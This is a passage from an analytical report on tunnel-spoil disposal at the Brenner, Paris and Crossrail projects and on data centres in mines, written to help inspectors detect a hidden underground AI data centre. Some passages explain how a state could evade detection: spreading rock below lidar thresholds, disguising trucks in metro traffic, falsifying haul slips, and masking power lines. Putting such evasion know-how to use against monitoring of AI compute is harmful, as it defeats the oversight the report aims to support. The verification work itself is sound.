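The hamlet of Siegreith lies below the deposit, with its nearest houses about 280 m away. The builders dug a 700 m access tunnel to keep traffic out of the hamlet. BBT SE also describes a 950 m tunnel that carries conveyor belts from the underground works straight to the valley, where four drop towers spread the rock along the deposit. BBT SE bought out a farm in the way of the fill and planned to move a chapel, a small hydroelectric plant, a water reservoir and a power cable.

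The stream was a bigger obstacle, because the Padasterbach drains about 12 km² of mountainside and the builders could not bury the valley floor while water was running along it. In the first design, much of the diversion was a culvert that would have had to bear the weight of up to 78 m of fill. Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung's *Deponie „Padastertal“* (2013) instead approved a 1,500 m diversion tunnel, of which 1,140 m runs through solid ground in the side of the valley. Until the tunnel was ready, contractors could only pile rock against the valley sides. They planned these first fills to hold the spoil from the diversion tunnel and one of the access tunnels. After the filling ends, the diversion tunnel will remain in use to take floodwater that the new stream bed cannot carry.

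Above the deposit, a rack catches driftwood and a barrier holds back boulders and mud. A basin below the deposit catches what gets through. According to BBT SE, a newly finished barrier protected Siegreith from mudslides during a storm in July 2012.

### Building up the fill

Before filling the valley floor, contractors lay a continuous strip of gravel along it, with pipes inside that can carry at least 750 litres of water a second at the foot of the deposit. A covering layer keeps fine material from clogging the gravel. Rain on the fill runs off through separate channels because the authority does not allow it to soak in.

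They then place the rock in layers 60 cm thick and compact each one with rollers. *Errichtung und Überwachung hoher Böschungen von Tunnelausbruchdeponien beim Bau des Brenner Basistunnels* (Orsi, Rapp and Burger, 2016) describes how the company checks the result. Instruments on the moving roller measure stiffness. Staff also drop weights onto test plates, weigh the rock dug from small pits of known volume, and take readings with a density probe. Tests at the Padastertal and another large deposit gave densities of about 2.0 to 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre. Solid schist has a density of about 2.7, so the highest readings would leave almost no air between the pieces and cannot be typical of the whole fill.

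The steepness of the sides depends on the friction between the pieces of rock. For a long slope of dry rubble, engineers estimate the safety factor, which compares the available strength with the strength needed to prevent a slide:

safety factor = tan(friction angle) ÷ tan(slope angle)

Rubble with a friction angle of 38°, a reasonable textbook value, has a safety factor of about 1.35 on a 30° slope. If the slope becomes saturated and water seeps down through it, the water pressure removes almost half of the friction. The safety factor then drops to about 0.74 and the slope fails, which is why the drains matter. The authority also required the contractor to test the strength of large samples of spoil, before and during filling, and to recalculate the stability of the slopes from the results. Surveyors measure fixed points on the slopes to detect any movement.

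The builders shape a new stream bed on top of the finished fill, along the right-hand side of the valley. The bed sits on a sealing layer 1.5 m thick, which they planned to make from processed tunnel spoil. They have to finish the bed in steps of no more than 30 m as the filling advances. They add topsoil and plants last. The design replaces most of the old spruce forest with pasture and scattered groups of trees.

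### Floods, water chemistry and consent

Even if the fill is stable, the stream could erode it, and the new stream bed is steeper than the old one. The authority's expert on torrents and avalanches warned that the loose rock would then become a source of debris. He thought danger to people in Siegreith was conceivable but unlikely, as long as the channels are kept clear and the barriers are maintained permanently. According to a later change to the permit, Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung's *Deponie „Padastertal“* (2020), the authority ordered BBT SE in 2019 to carry out a repair plan for the deposit's surface water.

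Tunnel spoil also changes the chemistry of water that passes through it. Explosives leave nitrogen compounds on the rock, and shotcrete makes water alkaline. The Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung allowed three times the usual limits for ammonium, nitrite, nitrate and phosphate at the Padastertal, but only for otherwise clean rock. In 2013 it added three stations, one upstream of the works and two downstream, that record the acidity of the water at least once a minute. A chemical difference between the water upstream and downstream of a valley fill could help an inspector recognise fresh spoil, although the difference would probably fade as rain washed the rock.

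The land belonged to the municipality, a farming cooperative, the federal forestry company, the Austrian state and several private owners. Users of a forest road objected in 2012 and 2013 that the changes would cut off the upper valley, but the authority rejected their objection. Another owner withdrew her objections after BBT SE bought her land. The authority announced the hearings on a village noticeboard and on the internet. It required the geological and geotechnical supervisors to submit yearly reports with plans and photographs.

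A secretive government could overrule the owners and publish nothing, but it would still have to manage the stream, because a blocked valley fills with water. It would need the intake, the diversion tunnel, the debris basins and a road for the diggers that empty the basins. Flood works of that size above a small hamlet would be a reason to look more closely at the ground between them.

### How much rock the project produces

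*Main Aspects of Tunnel Muck Recycling* (Bellopede, Brusco and colleagues, 2011) and Orsi and colleagues (2016) both give 17 million m³ of excavated rock for the Brenner project. A later BBT SE brochure, *The Brenner Base Tunnel*, which has the same title as the one on disposal sites, gives 21.5 million m³. The difference has three possible explanations.

If 17 million m³ is the volume of the solid rock and 21.5 million m³ is the volume of the same rock after compaction, the rock swelled by 26%, which is normal for placed rock. The tunnel's dimensions support this interpretation. Rail Cargo Group's *Tubbings Delivered by Rail Save 45,000 Trucks* gives the total length of all the tunnels as 230 km. Over that length, a solid volume of 17 million m³ implies an average diameter of 9.7 m, and 21.5 million m³ implies 10.9 m. The larger average looks too big, because the main tubes are only about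 8 m wide inside their lining and the exploratory tunnel below them is narrower still.

Orsi and colleagues write that the 17 million m³ goes into five large deposits, while the 21.5 million m³ includes rock for recycling, so the smaller figure might leave out the recycled part. But Bellopede and colleagues use the smaller figure for all the excavated rock, and the capacities in BBT SE's brochure on disposal sites add up to only 15.75 million m³.

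The larger figure is newer, but small changes in design can't explain the difference, because an extra 4.5 million m³ of solid rock would equal about 60 km of additional tunnel.

Swell most likely explains the difference, though the published figures could also differ in scope. The main reason to doubt swell is that BBT SE describes the 21.5 million m³ as material removed from the tunnel, which suggests loose rock, not compacted rock. Bellopede and colleagues put the loose volume at 1.5 times the solid volume for blasted rock and 1.7 times for bored rock, so 17 million m³ of solid rock would become at least 25 million m³ when loose, more than the reported figure. In any case, 21.5 million m³ is almost certainly not the volume of the excavated space.

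BBT SE's project descriptions do not give a reuse percentage, but the capacity of the deposits allows a rough estimate. If the 21.5 million m³ is compacted rock and the deposits fill up completely, about 27% goes elsewhere. If it is loose rock with a swell of 50%, and the deposits hold rock at 1.3 times its solid volume, the share is about 15%. Both estimates are well below the Gotthard's 65%, which also includes embankments and fill for other projects.

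The share is low mostly because of the rock. Voit, Bergmeister and colleagues found the project's quartz phyllite, a thinly layered rock rich in mica, unsuitable for concrete (*Tunnel spoil recycling for concrete production at the Brenner Base tunnel*). In 2014, Orsi, Burger and Nocker expected about 12 million m³ of rock on the Austrian side to go to deposits because it was unsuitable as aggregate (*Tunnelausbruchdeponie Padastertal*). However, Murr, Cordes and colleagues report that planners had meant to dump schist that tests later cleared for recycling (*Autarkic aggregate supply recycled tunnel spoil Brenner Base Tunnel*). In 2020, the authority approved a plant on the Padastertal site to turn spoil into concrete aggregate.

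Reusing tunnel rock elsewhere can delay a valley fill, because the design depends on having enough rock. Plössnig estimated that if 1 million m³ were diverted, replacing it with soil from other building sites in the area could take another ten years. The finished fill would then contain material from many places, and its volume would no longer match the volume of rock dug from the tunnel.

### What remains after replanting

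Grass can cover bare rock within a few years, and trees within a few decades. Plössnig expected the forest to need at least 50 years to recover its basic functions, and the damage to the landscape to need at least 100 years to fall to a moderate level. He thought people would always notice the deposit as something foreign. Geologists could recognise the valley's new shape even under a mature forest. The original valley was V-shaped, with a gorge in its upper part. The finished one will have a broad floor up to 80 m higher, ending in a steep artificial slope, with a sealed stream bed along one side.

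They would have more trouble working out how much rock came from each tunnel. According to the permit, only about 5.55 million of the 7.7 million m³ was to come from the nearest construction section. The fill also mixes bored and blasted spoil. BBT SE's *The construction lot in figures* describes a 29 km section that supplies the deposit, with boring machines digging about half of it and crews blasting the rest.

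Compaction adds more uncertainty, as it does with any surveyed fill. The deposit would hold 5.7 million m³ of solid rock at an average density of 2.0 tonnes per cubic metre, and 6.8 million m³ at 2.4. The difference is more than twice the volume of the example complex.

### Finding a fill by comparing elevation models

An elevation model is a grid of heights covering an area of land. Subtracting an old model from a new one shows how much the surface has risen or fallen in each cell. Multiplying each change by the area of the cell and adding up the results gives the volume of the fill. The Padastertal deposit covers about 250 cells in a model with cells 30 m across.

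An elevation model from before the filling exists for most of the inhabited world. In February 2000 the space shuttle mapped the land between 60° north and 56° south by radar, and about 90% of the heights it measured in Europe and Asia are within roughly 6 m of the true value. The German TanDEM-X satellites mapped the whole world between 2010 and 2015, and the specification for the Copernicus model made from their data requires 90% of heights to be within 4 m. Pairs of high-resolution satellite photographs can give heights with typical errors of about 1 m or less on open ground. Airborne laser scanning, or lidar, is accurate to about 10 cm on open ground and a few tens of centimetres under trees, where some of the pulses pass between the leaves and reflect off the soil.

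Both models contain errors, so the error in the difference is larger than in either one:

error of the difference = √(error of old model² + error of new model²)

A change must be about twice this size for an analyst to be 95% confident that it is real. The table applies this rule to a single grid cell, with each 90% figure converted to a standard error. The last column shows how far the example complex's 650,000 m³ would spread at the smallest detectable depth.

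| Models compared | Standard errors | Smallest reliable change | Area of the example fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle radar and Copernicus | 3.8 m and 2.4 m | 9 m | 7 ha |
| Two satellite photo models | 1 m each | 2.8 m | 23 ha |
| Two lidar surveys, forest | 0.3 m each | 0.8 m | 78 ha |
| Two lidar surveys, open ground | 0.1 m each | 0.3 m | 230 ha |

A fill averaging 34 m deep stands out in any of these comparisons. Rock from the example complex would be harder to detect. If it were heaped 10 m deep on open land, it would barely show up in the free satellite models. At 1 m deep, it would be indistinguishable from the noise in individual cells of those models, though a lidar survey would easily find it. To avoid detection by lidar on open ground, the builders would have to spread the rock less than about 30 cm deep over more than 200 hectares and then cover it all with soil.

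Averaging over many cells can reveal thinner fills because random errors partly cancel out. Neighbouring cells often share the same error, however, so averaging helps less than it would if the errors were independent. Analysts correct for part of the shared error by checking nearby ground that should not have moved, such as bare rock or old roads. On flat farmland, satellite models might then reveal a fill one or two metres deep over tens of hectares.

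Height changes are harder to measure in mountain valleys. If one elevation model sits 5 m too far to the side, a 35° slope appears to rise or fall by 3.5 m. Trees can cause even larger errors, since radar and photographs record a surface near the treetops. If builders cut down a forest 25 m high and put 10 m of rock in its place, the measured surface drops by up to 15 m, so the site looks as if it had only been logged. If the site is replanted, the surface rises again, as it would with any young forest. Only lidar, or a comparison with maps of the bare ground, would reliably separate the rock from the trees.

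Most rises that such a search finds will have ordinary causes, including quarry heaps, landfills, road embankments and landslides. Many of these have a matching hole nearby. Tunnelling leaves its hole underground, so a large fill with no pit or cutting to supply it is worth visiting.

A state would be much safer adding the rock to a fill it had already declared. The spoil from the example complex would raise the flat top of the Padastertal deposit, which covers about 16 hectares, by only 4 m. Lidar would measure the extra height, but inspectors would still have to show that the added rock did not come from the railway. In 2016 the authority approved a higher stream bed and a new shape for the deposit, so a difference from the original plan would not be suspicious in itself.

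## The Grand Paris Express: excavated earth spread over many sites

The Grand Paris Express is a group of new metro lines around Paris, about 200 km long and 90% underground, with 68 stations. The Société des grands projets, a French state body formerly called the Société du Grand Paris, is building the lines. It had no empty valley like the Padastertal beside its worksites, so it has sent the excavated earth to quarries, landfills, parks and building works across the region and beyond.

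Thomas Gaudron, who manages excavated earth for the builder of the Grand Paris Express, puts the expected total at 49 million tonnes in *Grand Paris Express Gestion des déblais Economie circulaire* (2024). Crews had dug 32.9 million tonnes of this by the end of September 2024. At 2 tonnes per cubic metre, the density in the builder's plans, 49 million tonnes occupies 24.5 million m³ in the ground, or 49 times the volume of the 500,000 m³ example complex. An earlier estimate was 47 million tonnes, enough earth to raise the whole city of Paris by more than 20 cm, according to Batinfo's *To build the Grand Paris Express metro, 47 million tonnes of rubble*.

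### Where the earth went

*Que devient la terre extraite pour le Grand Paris Express* (2018), a summary by the state's regional environment agency, DRIEE Île-de-France, shows where the excavated earth went in 2017, an early year of digging.

| Destination in 2017 | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quarries | 451,000 | 48% |
| Landfills for inert waste | 321,600 | 34% |
| Landfills for non-hazardous waste | 155,200 | 16% |
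| Landfills for hazardous waste | 5,418 | 0.6% |
| Parks and building works | 4,821 | 0.5% |
| Reuse on the worksite | 4,446 | 0.5% |

A little over half of the earth went to Seine-et-Marne, the largely rural department east of Paris. The rest went to four other departments in the region and seven outside it. Ten sites took more than 35,000 tonnes each. With twelve departments receiving earth, there were at least twelve sites, and probably many more, because the region's inert-waste landfills alone numbered 19, according to a local deputy's count in the Assemblée nationale's *Le plan régional de prévention et de gestion des déchets*.

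Parks took more of the earth in later years. Gaudron reports that 1.15 million tonnes from Line 16 went to the Sempin plain, east of Paris, where contractors filled the galleries of an old underground quarry and shaped a park on top. That is nearly as much as the 1.35 million tonnes from the example complex. At Gagny, contractors poured 28,666 tonnes into another abandoned underground quarry from the surface. Earth placed that way doesn't raise the ground, so comparing elevation models would not reveal it. An open quarry filled to its old level, like the pit at Biasca, is almost as hard to recognise.

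Most hauls were probably a few tens of kilometres long, since 77.6% of the earth stayed within the Paris region. Two of the landfills, at Villeneuve-sous-Dammartin and Annet-sur-Marne, are a little over 20 km in a straight line from the worksites at Aubervilliers. The longest hauls went by river. Société du Grand Paris' *Details of our actions* reports that more than 140,000 tonnes travelled to a former oil refinery near Rouen, about 110 km from Paris.

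### Road, river and rail

The builder wanted 15% of the earth to travel by river or rail. By September 2022, barges had carried 3.7 million tonnes (13.7%), trains 370,000 tonnes (1.4%) and trucks the rest, according to Gaudron, in *Décarboner la construction*. Two years later, the cumulative share for river and rail had fallen to 13.2%, which implies that they carried only about 5% of the earth dug in those two years.

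A lack of quays and train slots was probably a bigger obstacle to using barges and trains than the extra loading needed to switch from truck to barge. When the builder compared transport bids for Line 15 East, it counted each such transfer as equal to only about 3.5 km of diesel trucking. At La Courneuve, where three boring machines started from one shaft, the builder had planned to use trains. It chose trucks after studies could not guarantee the repair of a disused line or enough regular slots for the two years of digging, as the transport ministry explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Évacuation des déblais des lignes 16 et 17 par camion*. Trucks need no reserved slot and can switch to another landfill the same day, which also makes them well suited to spreading earth over many sites.

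### Truck traffic at Fort d'Aubervilliers

The Société du Grand Paris's *Schéma directeur d'évacuation des déblais* (2016) sets out the expected traffic at each worksite on Line 15 East. At Fort d'Aubervilliers, in the north-eastern suburbs, the plan was to dig a station pit and then launch a boring machine from it. Together, these would remove 545,000 m³, slightly more than the volume excavated for the example complex.

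| | Fort d'Aubervilliers (plan) | Example complex |
|---|---|---|
| In-situ volume | 545,000 m³ | 500,000 m³ |
| Density | 2.0 t/m³ | 2.7 t/m³ |
| Mass | 1.09 million t | 1.35 million t |
| Payload | 16–20 t | 27 t |
| Truckloads | 54,500–68,000 | 50,000 |
| Movements per in-situ m³ | 0.20–0.25 | 0.20 |
| Truckloads a day | 60 for the station, 90–120 for the tunnel | 50 |

The number of movements per cubic metre is similar because the Paris earth is lighter than granite but the trucks carry less. The daily traffic is about twice as heavy because the boring machine digs faster, averaging 900 m³ a day against 500 m³ in the example. If the gate were open ten hours a day, a truck would pass through it about every three minutes. On the machine's fastest days, at 1,800 m³, the traffic would double.

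These figures are forecasts, but Gaudron gives almost the same ones for the project under way, with one machine producing 1,000 m³ a day, enough for 100 trucks or one river convoy. Where a worksite has a quay, almost all of this traffic stays off the roads. The plan for the Canal Saint-Denis site, which would handle 595,000 m³, called for two to nine barges a day during tunnelling, depending on their size. A conveyor about 500 m long would bring earth to the same quay from the Stade de France station.

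A hundred trucks a day are much easier to notice at a single gate than in a region full of building sites. At Gaudron's rate of 100 trucks a day per machine, the 22 boring machines running at the project's peak would have filled 2,200 trucks a day. Even so, the metro was expected to add only 10 to 20% to the region's construction waste, according to DRIEE Île-de-France's *Guide d’orientation « Acceptation des déblais et terres excavées »* (2018). Rock from the example complex, removed over four years, would add about 1%. A state that dug near a large city could hide its trucks in that traffic, whereas 50 loaded trucks a day would stand out on a quiet mountain road. It could also bring the rock out at several places. The plan allows about ten trucks a day for each small ventilation or emergency shaft, so five such shafts could handle all 50.

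### Soft ground and hard rock

Most of the Paris spoil is soft ground, not hard rock. The station pit at Fort d'Aubervilliers passes through made ground, gypsum and marl, green sand, a weak limestone and more sand. The builder's plan advised against reusing the limestone, the green sand and the gypsum layers, which together make up 59% of the pit. It assumed that earth would swell by 30% when dug by excavators and by 40% when dug by boring machines, well below the 60% typical of hard rock.

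Excavating the same volume of granite would produce 35% more weight. Removing it from the example complex would take 67,500 to 84,000 loads in trucks carrying 16 to 20 tonnes. The granite would also take up more room at its destination, but it would be easier to dispose of because clean granite can be sold, whereas contractors usually have to pay someone to take wet marl.

Hard rock is also easier to account for by weight. Boring machines in soft ground inject water and foam to make the earth flow, and the weighbridge weighs that water along with the earth. Davis and Mellings report that the clay under London contained 20–30% water, relative to its dry weight, before excavation and 30–40% afterwards, which adds about 8% to the weight. In a rock balance for a 500,000 m³ hole, the added water would be counted as another 40,000 m³ of excavated earth. The error would be much smaller in granite,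 which holds very little water.

The type of rock also affects how well a deposit blends in. Marl from a metro tunnel blends into a quarry near Paris because the ground there has similar layers. Granite would look foreign there to any geologist, as marl would in a granite region.

### Following a load from worksite to receiver

In its 2017 model agreement with receiving sites, *Trame de l'accord de partenariat*, the builder, Société du Grand Paris, promised to trace all of its earth to the final destination and set a target of reusing at least 70% of it. The reuse rate had reached 55% by September 2024, counting quarry backfill as reuse.

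French rules classify excavated earth as inert, non-hazardous or hazardous waste, and each class may go only to sites permitted to take it, so testing comes first. During planning, the builder assumed that the top 10 m of a pit was polluted wherever borehole samples exceeded the limits for inert waste. It assumed that earth from the deep tunnels was clean unless it was naturally rich in sulphates, which dissolve out of gypsum. Laboratories then analyse the earth as crews dig it out.

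Each load travels with a slip in a standard format. One weighbridge records the load's weight as it leaves the worksite and another as it reaches the receiver. The slips go into a single digital system called TrEx, which the builder's staff can consult in real time. If a truck leaves with 20 tonnes and arrives with 12, or never arrives, the two entries will not match.

The weighings do not reveal whether a driver has dumped one load and picked up another of the same weight. A satellite tracker on the truck would help, but Gaudron notes that contractors have seldom offered one. The Société du Grand Paris has warned publicly that some dishonest subcontractors abandon earth at illegal dumps to increase their profits. It now works with the national environmental police to improve the tracking.

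The records have already helped officials find a particular kind of earth after burial. Some of the spoil may contain pyrite, an iron mineral that produces acid when exposed to air and water. In the Assemblée nationale's *Pollution des sols et des eaux par de la pyrite* (2022), a deputy for Seine-et-Marne complained about the landfills in her district. An answer published by the Assemblée nationale gave the amount of suspect earth at two of them: 67,000 tonnes at Villeneuve-sous-Dammartin and 100,000 tonnes at Annet-sur-Marne. Similar records could help an inspector find spoil from a particular tunnel, if the slips gave its true origin.

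### Crossrail and Wallasea Island

Most large projects spread their spoil over several sites, as London Reconnections' *The End of the Earth* points out, so dispersal is not suspicious in itself. Crossrail, the railway under London, was unusual because it planned to send most of its spoil to one place, Wallasea Island on the Essex coast, where the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds needed earth to turn farmland back into marsh.

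A conveyor brought clay from the western tunnels to a railway siding at Westbourne Park. Trains took it to Northfleet in Kent, and ships carried it from there to the island. By September 2013, more than 860 trains had carried a million tonnes in 15 months, according to Crossrail (2013). That is about 1,160 tonnes a train, compared with the 1,350 tonnes assumed in the worked example. At that load, moving the rock from the example complex would take about 1,160 trips instead of 1,000. Most of the station and shaft sites in central London had no railway or quay, so lorries took their spoil to a wharf in east London or straight to other disposal sites.

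Landers (2022) gives about 3.2 million tonnes as the amount delivered to Wallasea between August 2012 and April 2015. ITV's *Millions of tonnes of excavated Crossrail clay creates RSPB sanctuary in Essex* (2022) gives 3 million tonnes in 1,528 shipments, or about 2,000 tonnes per shipment. Each shipment carried as much as about a hundred 20-tonne lorries.

This route needed far more preparation than trucking. *Excavated Materials Story* (Mellings and Limna, 2017) describes a new 180 m jetty at Wallasea, an 800 m conveyor and two transfer sites with their own wharves. Contractors took about a year and a half to build the jetty and conveyor. The jetty could unload up to 10,000 tonnes in 24 hours. Northfleet had room to store a year's deliveries, so trains and tunnelling could continue when the ships stopped.

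According to *Wallasea Island Wild Coast project*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, the builders made seven artificial islands and removed 300 m of sea wall to flood 115 hectares of farmland. Spread evenly over that area, 3.2 million tonnes of clay would be only about 1.4 m deep. A layer that thin would be hard to measure with the free satellite elevation models, but the islands and the missing wall are easy to see in before-and-after photographs.

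Wallasea received less than half of the 7 million tonnes that Crossrail dug, although the plan had been to send 4.6 million. The eastern tunnels ran into wet sand, which mixed with the clay on the conveyors and made it too weak and runny to ship safely. Davis and Mellings explain that a flat-bottomed ship could capsize if such a load slid sideways in rough water. River barges with V-shaped holds could carry it, but they were not allowed out to sea. The wet earth went by barge to a farm on the Thames and by lorry to a new golf course. Chalk from another tunnel was unsuitable for the marsh and went mainly to a landfill. Ten sites took most of Crossrail's spoil.

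The 13.2% in Paris is a share of weight, so it isn't comparable with the 80% of spoil that Crossrail reports moving by rail or water. Crossrail's figure is a share of tonne-kilometres, which multiply weight by distance, so longer journeys count for more. The sea journey to Wallasea was about 120 km. If half the earth went 120 km by ship and the other half 20 km by lorry, ships would account for 86% of the tonne-kilometres.

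### Smaller deposits, more people

A builder who wanted to leave no large deposit could divide the earth much more finely than either project did. The Paris builder invited offers from development projects that needed at least 5,000 m³ of placed earth, according to CCI Business Grand Paris. The 650,000 m³ from the example complex would supply 130 sites with that minimum amount. Each would get about 385 truckloads, enough to cover a square 50 m on a side to a depth of 2 m. Lidar would detect each deposit on open ground, but any of them could pass for a noise barrier, a sports ground or the base of a warehouse.

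The drivers are manageable. If each makes four round trips a day, 50 daily loads take 12 or 13 drivers, who need not know what the tunnel is for. The 130 landowners or site managers receiving the earth would be harder to manage, because each has workers and neighbours who would see the trucks arrive. A dishonest driver could also attract the police by dumping a load beside a road to save time. Under the Paris system, the job would generate 50,000 slips and 100,000 weighings. A builder who used one valley and a conveyor belt would need almost none of these people or records, but anyone could measure the whole volume in one place.

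Cost would not be much of an obstacle to spreading the rock over many sites. Cemex UK's *Future in Action* reports a contract of more than €200 million to test, transport and place 7.5 million tonnes from Line 15 East. At that rate, about €27 a tonne, dispersing the rock from the example complex would cost about €36 million, a small part of the price of a large AI data centre.

### Records kept by the state

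Records contain many errors even when nobody falsifies them. Crossrail required a transfer note with each load and had contractors enter their totals in a shared database. Mellings and Limna report that gate staff filled in notes wrongly and office administrators chose the wrong waste class. Contractors also entered the same wharf under several names, and some reported in tonnes while others used cubic metres. The software did not convert between the two accurately enough, so Crossrail had to correct the conversions using its own figures for volume and weight. It also had to assign extra staff to check the entries.

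As at the Gotthard, forecasts are too imprecise to use as a baseline. Crossrail expected to excavate 6 million tonnes but excavated more than 7 million. At 2 tonnes per cubic metre, the difference is at least 500,000 m³, as much as the whole example complex. The Paris forecast rose from about 40 million tonnes in the 2016 plan to 49 million in 2024.

A state that was openly building a metro could exploit this uncertainty by sending trucks from a secret site to the same landfills, with slips naming a metro station as the origin. The example's 1.35 million tonnes would add less than 3% to the project's total, well within the error from water alone. If the slips all named Fort d'Aubervilliers, however, they would more than double that station's figure, so inspectors would need a separate rock balance for each worksite. The state could then divide the false slips among dozens of stations. If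 the secret site were in hard rock, testing at the landfill would still be a good check, since granite cannot have come from a pit in marl and sand.

In Paris, the state owns the builder, writes the guidance for landfills and runs the environmental police. It has also legislated for a national database of excavated earth movements, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The records are still fairly credible because many of the haulage firms and receivers are private companies with their own accounts, and members of parliament can demand figures. Where the state also controls the haulage firms and landfills, and nobody can question it in public, even a complete digital archive is weak evidence of where the earth went. Central storage may make falsification easier, since a few officials could alter every entry, whereas paper notes would be spread across hundreds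 of offices.

Inspectors should therefore choose some receivers themselves and compare the receivers' weighbridge logs, invoices and fuel purchases with the central record. Landfill operators also survey their sites to measure the remaining space. If a landfill has filled faster than its declared deliveries can explain, someone has left loads out of the record.

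## Data centres in mines: rock sold as a product

Limestone miners sell rock that a tunnel builder would often have to pay someone to take. Customers use it in roads, foundations and concrete, so no heap remains, and the mine's owner is left with a large, dry space. Some owners rent out such space for warehouses and, in a few cases, data centres. Inspectors would already know that the space existed, but would have to find out what was in it.

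### Room-and-pillar mining in Kansas City

SubTropolis is a business park inside a limestone mine in Kansas City, Missouri. Midwest Precote, a paving and crushed-stone company, began mining there in 1945, according to *A Legacy of Development*, a history by the present owner, Hunt Midwest. The Kansas City Public Library's *KC is a city of caves and tunnels* explains that most mines in the area run sideways into the rock, so trucks can drive in without descending a shaft.

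The miners used the room-and-pillar method. They removed the limestone in a regular grid and left square pillars to hold up the roof. SubTropolis Technology Center, the data centre campus inside the mine, gives the pillars as 25 feet (7.6 m) square, with their centres 65 feet (19.8 m) apart. That leaves rooms 40 feet (12.2 m) wide:

share of rock removed = 1 − (pillar width ÷ pillar spacing)² = 1 − (25 ÷ 65)² = 85%

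Hunt Midwest's *Available industrial space at SubTropolis* gives the total area as 14 million square feet (130 hectares), of which the company has developed 10 million square feet since 1964. Startland News' *Inside KC's SubTropolis* (2024) describes ceilings 16 feet (4.9 m) high. At that height throughout, the mine would have about 5.4 million m³ of open space if the stated area includes the pillars, or 6.3 million m³ if it does not. Even the lower figure is almost 11 times the volume of the 500,000 m³ example complex, and the undeveloped part could hold three such complexes. In 2026 the supplies company Grainger opened a warehouse there that is probably bigger than the example complex.

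At 2.6 tonnes per cubic metre, 5.4 million m³ of limestone weighs 14 million tonnes. Moving it would take about 520,000 loads in 27-tonne trucks, or 26 loads every working day for 80 years. That is half the daily traffic of the example complex, and similar to the traffic at an ordinary quarry. Much of the stone was probably used as base for the region's roads.

The size of this well-known site is uncertain. Emery Sapp & Sons, a contractor that has worked there for a decade, gives the area as 55 million square feet. That figure may include mined rooms that the owner has no plans to develop. At the same ceiling height, the difference between the two figures is equivalent to more than 30 example complexes.

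### The data centres in American limestone mines

LightEdge, a hosting company, became the first data centre tenant at SubTropolis in 2014. HostingJournalist's *LightEdge Opens 60,000 Sq Ft Underground Colocation Facility in Kansas City* gives the facility's area as about 5,600 m², or 0.4% of the owner's figure for the mine. Hunt Midwest has another 37,000 m² available immediately for data centres and plans up to 186,000 m². Mission Critical's *Hunt Midwest adding SubTech data center at SubTropolis* describes an early plan for an initial electricity supply of 30 MW.

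Other old mines have similar tenants. Baxtel's directory page *LightEdge Kansas City* reports that Iron Mountain, a records storage company, has a data centre 110 feet below ground elsewhere in Kansas City. *Corporations dig deeper* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company rents out about 31,000 m² of data centre space at its larger site, a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Across the river from Kansas City, a data centre shares a mine with a whiskey distillery. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Parkville Commercial Underground* reports that mining there ended in the 1940s and that only 385,000 of more than a million square feet are available to rent. The same organisation's *Hollowed Earth* reports that there are a couple of dozen underground business parks in former American limestone mines.

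These sites have plenty of room, but the largest AI companies have mostly built on the surface. In 2024 Google announced a $1 billion data centre campus, partly for AI, in the business park that Hunt Midwest owns above SubTropolis. A state with a similar pair of sites could power a hidden data centre from the substations of the declared one, and observers would attribute the power lines to the visible buildings.

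### Trentino DataMine: halls dug in a working mine

Trentino DataMine, a company owned by the University of Trento and four local firms, had new halls dug for its Intacture data centre in a working dolomite mine in northern Italy. The mine's operators grind the dolomite, a rock similar to limestone, into powder for construction mortar, according to *Engineers Versus Peasants?*, an ethnographic study of the project. They had already opened earlier rooms to fruit growers, who store more than 40,000 tonnes of apples there a year. A provincial law of 2006 allows companies to use mine voids for farm storage and other activities.

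Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Inaugurato a Predaia il primo data center in una miniera attiva* (2026) reports that the project to build a data centre in an active mine at Predaia extracted and reused 63,000 m³ of dolomite. The rock probably went into mortar, the mine's main product. Excavation finished in 2024, the equipment was installed in 2025, and the data centre opened in June 2026. It can draw up to 6 MW, and its computers can reach about 200 petaflops when running AI models, roughly the output of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design. It is a small regional facility, far smaller than those used to train leading AI models.

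The province also gives the dimensions of the halls, so a simple rock balance is possible. There are two halls, 12 m wide and 7 m high. If each is 170 m long, their combined volume is:

2 × 170 m × 12 m × 7 m = 28,560 m³

The halls account for only 45% of the reported rock. If the 63,000 m³ is loose rock with a swell of 60%, the excavated space is about 39,000 m³ and the halls make up 73% of it. The rest presumably came from access tunnels, plant rooms and a 40 m shaft to the surface offices, but the published figures leave between 11,000 and 34,000 m³ unexplained. The larger amount would be enough for two more halls. The project is public and there is no reason to suspect a hidden hall, but an inspector would need the mine survey to rule one out.

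If all 63,000 m³ was solid rock, it weighed about 176,000 tonnes and would have filled 6,500 trucks. A mine can absorb that much rock without extra traffic if its crews dig the halls in place of rooms they would otherwise have dug. The local disputes in the ethnographic study were about water and land rather than the rock. Residents feared for their water supply, and about 50 of them tried to stop the sale of common land, including 17,000 m² of woodland, for the surface buildings. In May 2024 the company moved those buildings to private land.

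### Lefdal: a disused mine in Norway

Lefdal Mine Datacenter opened in 2017 beside a fjord in western Norway, in a former mine for olivine, a green mineral used in steelmaking. The miners left chambers on several levels, connected by a wide road. The data centre company puts up separate buildings inside these chambers, so it needs little new excavation. BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a reprint of a trade magazine feature, gives the area as 120,000 m² on three levels, with two more levels set aside for later.

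According to the same feature, customers were using 80 MW. When the investor 3i Infrastructure agreed to buy a majority stake in March 2026, it reported 37 MW in operation and another 43 MW under contract and construction. These add up to 80 MW, so the feature probably counted capacity that was not yet running. 3i Infrastructure completed the purchase in August (3i Infrastructure, 2026). Most of the old caverns are still empty, according to a later BeBeez report.

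From outside, the site blends into the rock face. Its chief commercial officer, Mats Andersson, describes this as an advantage over the usual big grey building and says no neighbour has ever complained. The data centre still needs a regional power line and cold water from the fjord, but an observer could not tell from either how many chambers are in use.

Judging by Lefdal's halls, a modern data centre could probably fit several times Intacture's power into the same excavated volume. Intacture needed 10,500 m³ of excavation per megawatt, and at that rate the example complex would hold about 48 MW. A standard Lefdal hall supplies 10 to 15 MW from a building 12 m high with up to 800 m² of computer space on each floor. A building with that floor area takes up less than 1,000 m³ per megawatt, which would put more than 500 MW in the example complex. The real limit would be lower because roads,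 cooling equipment and transformers also need space.

### Why interest grew in 2026

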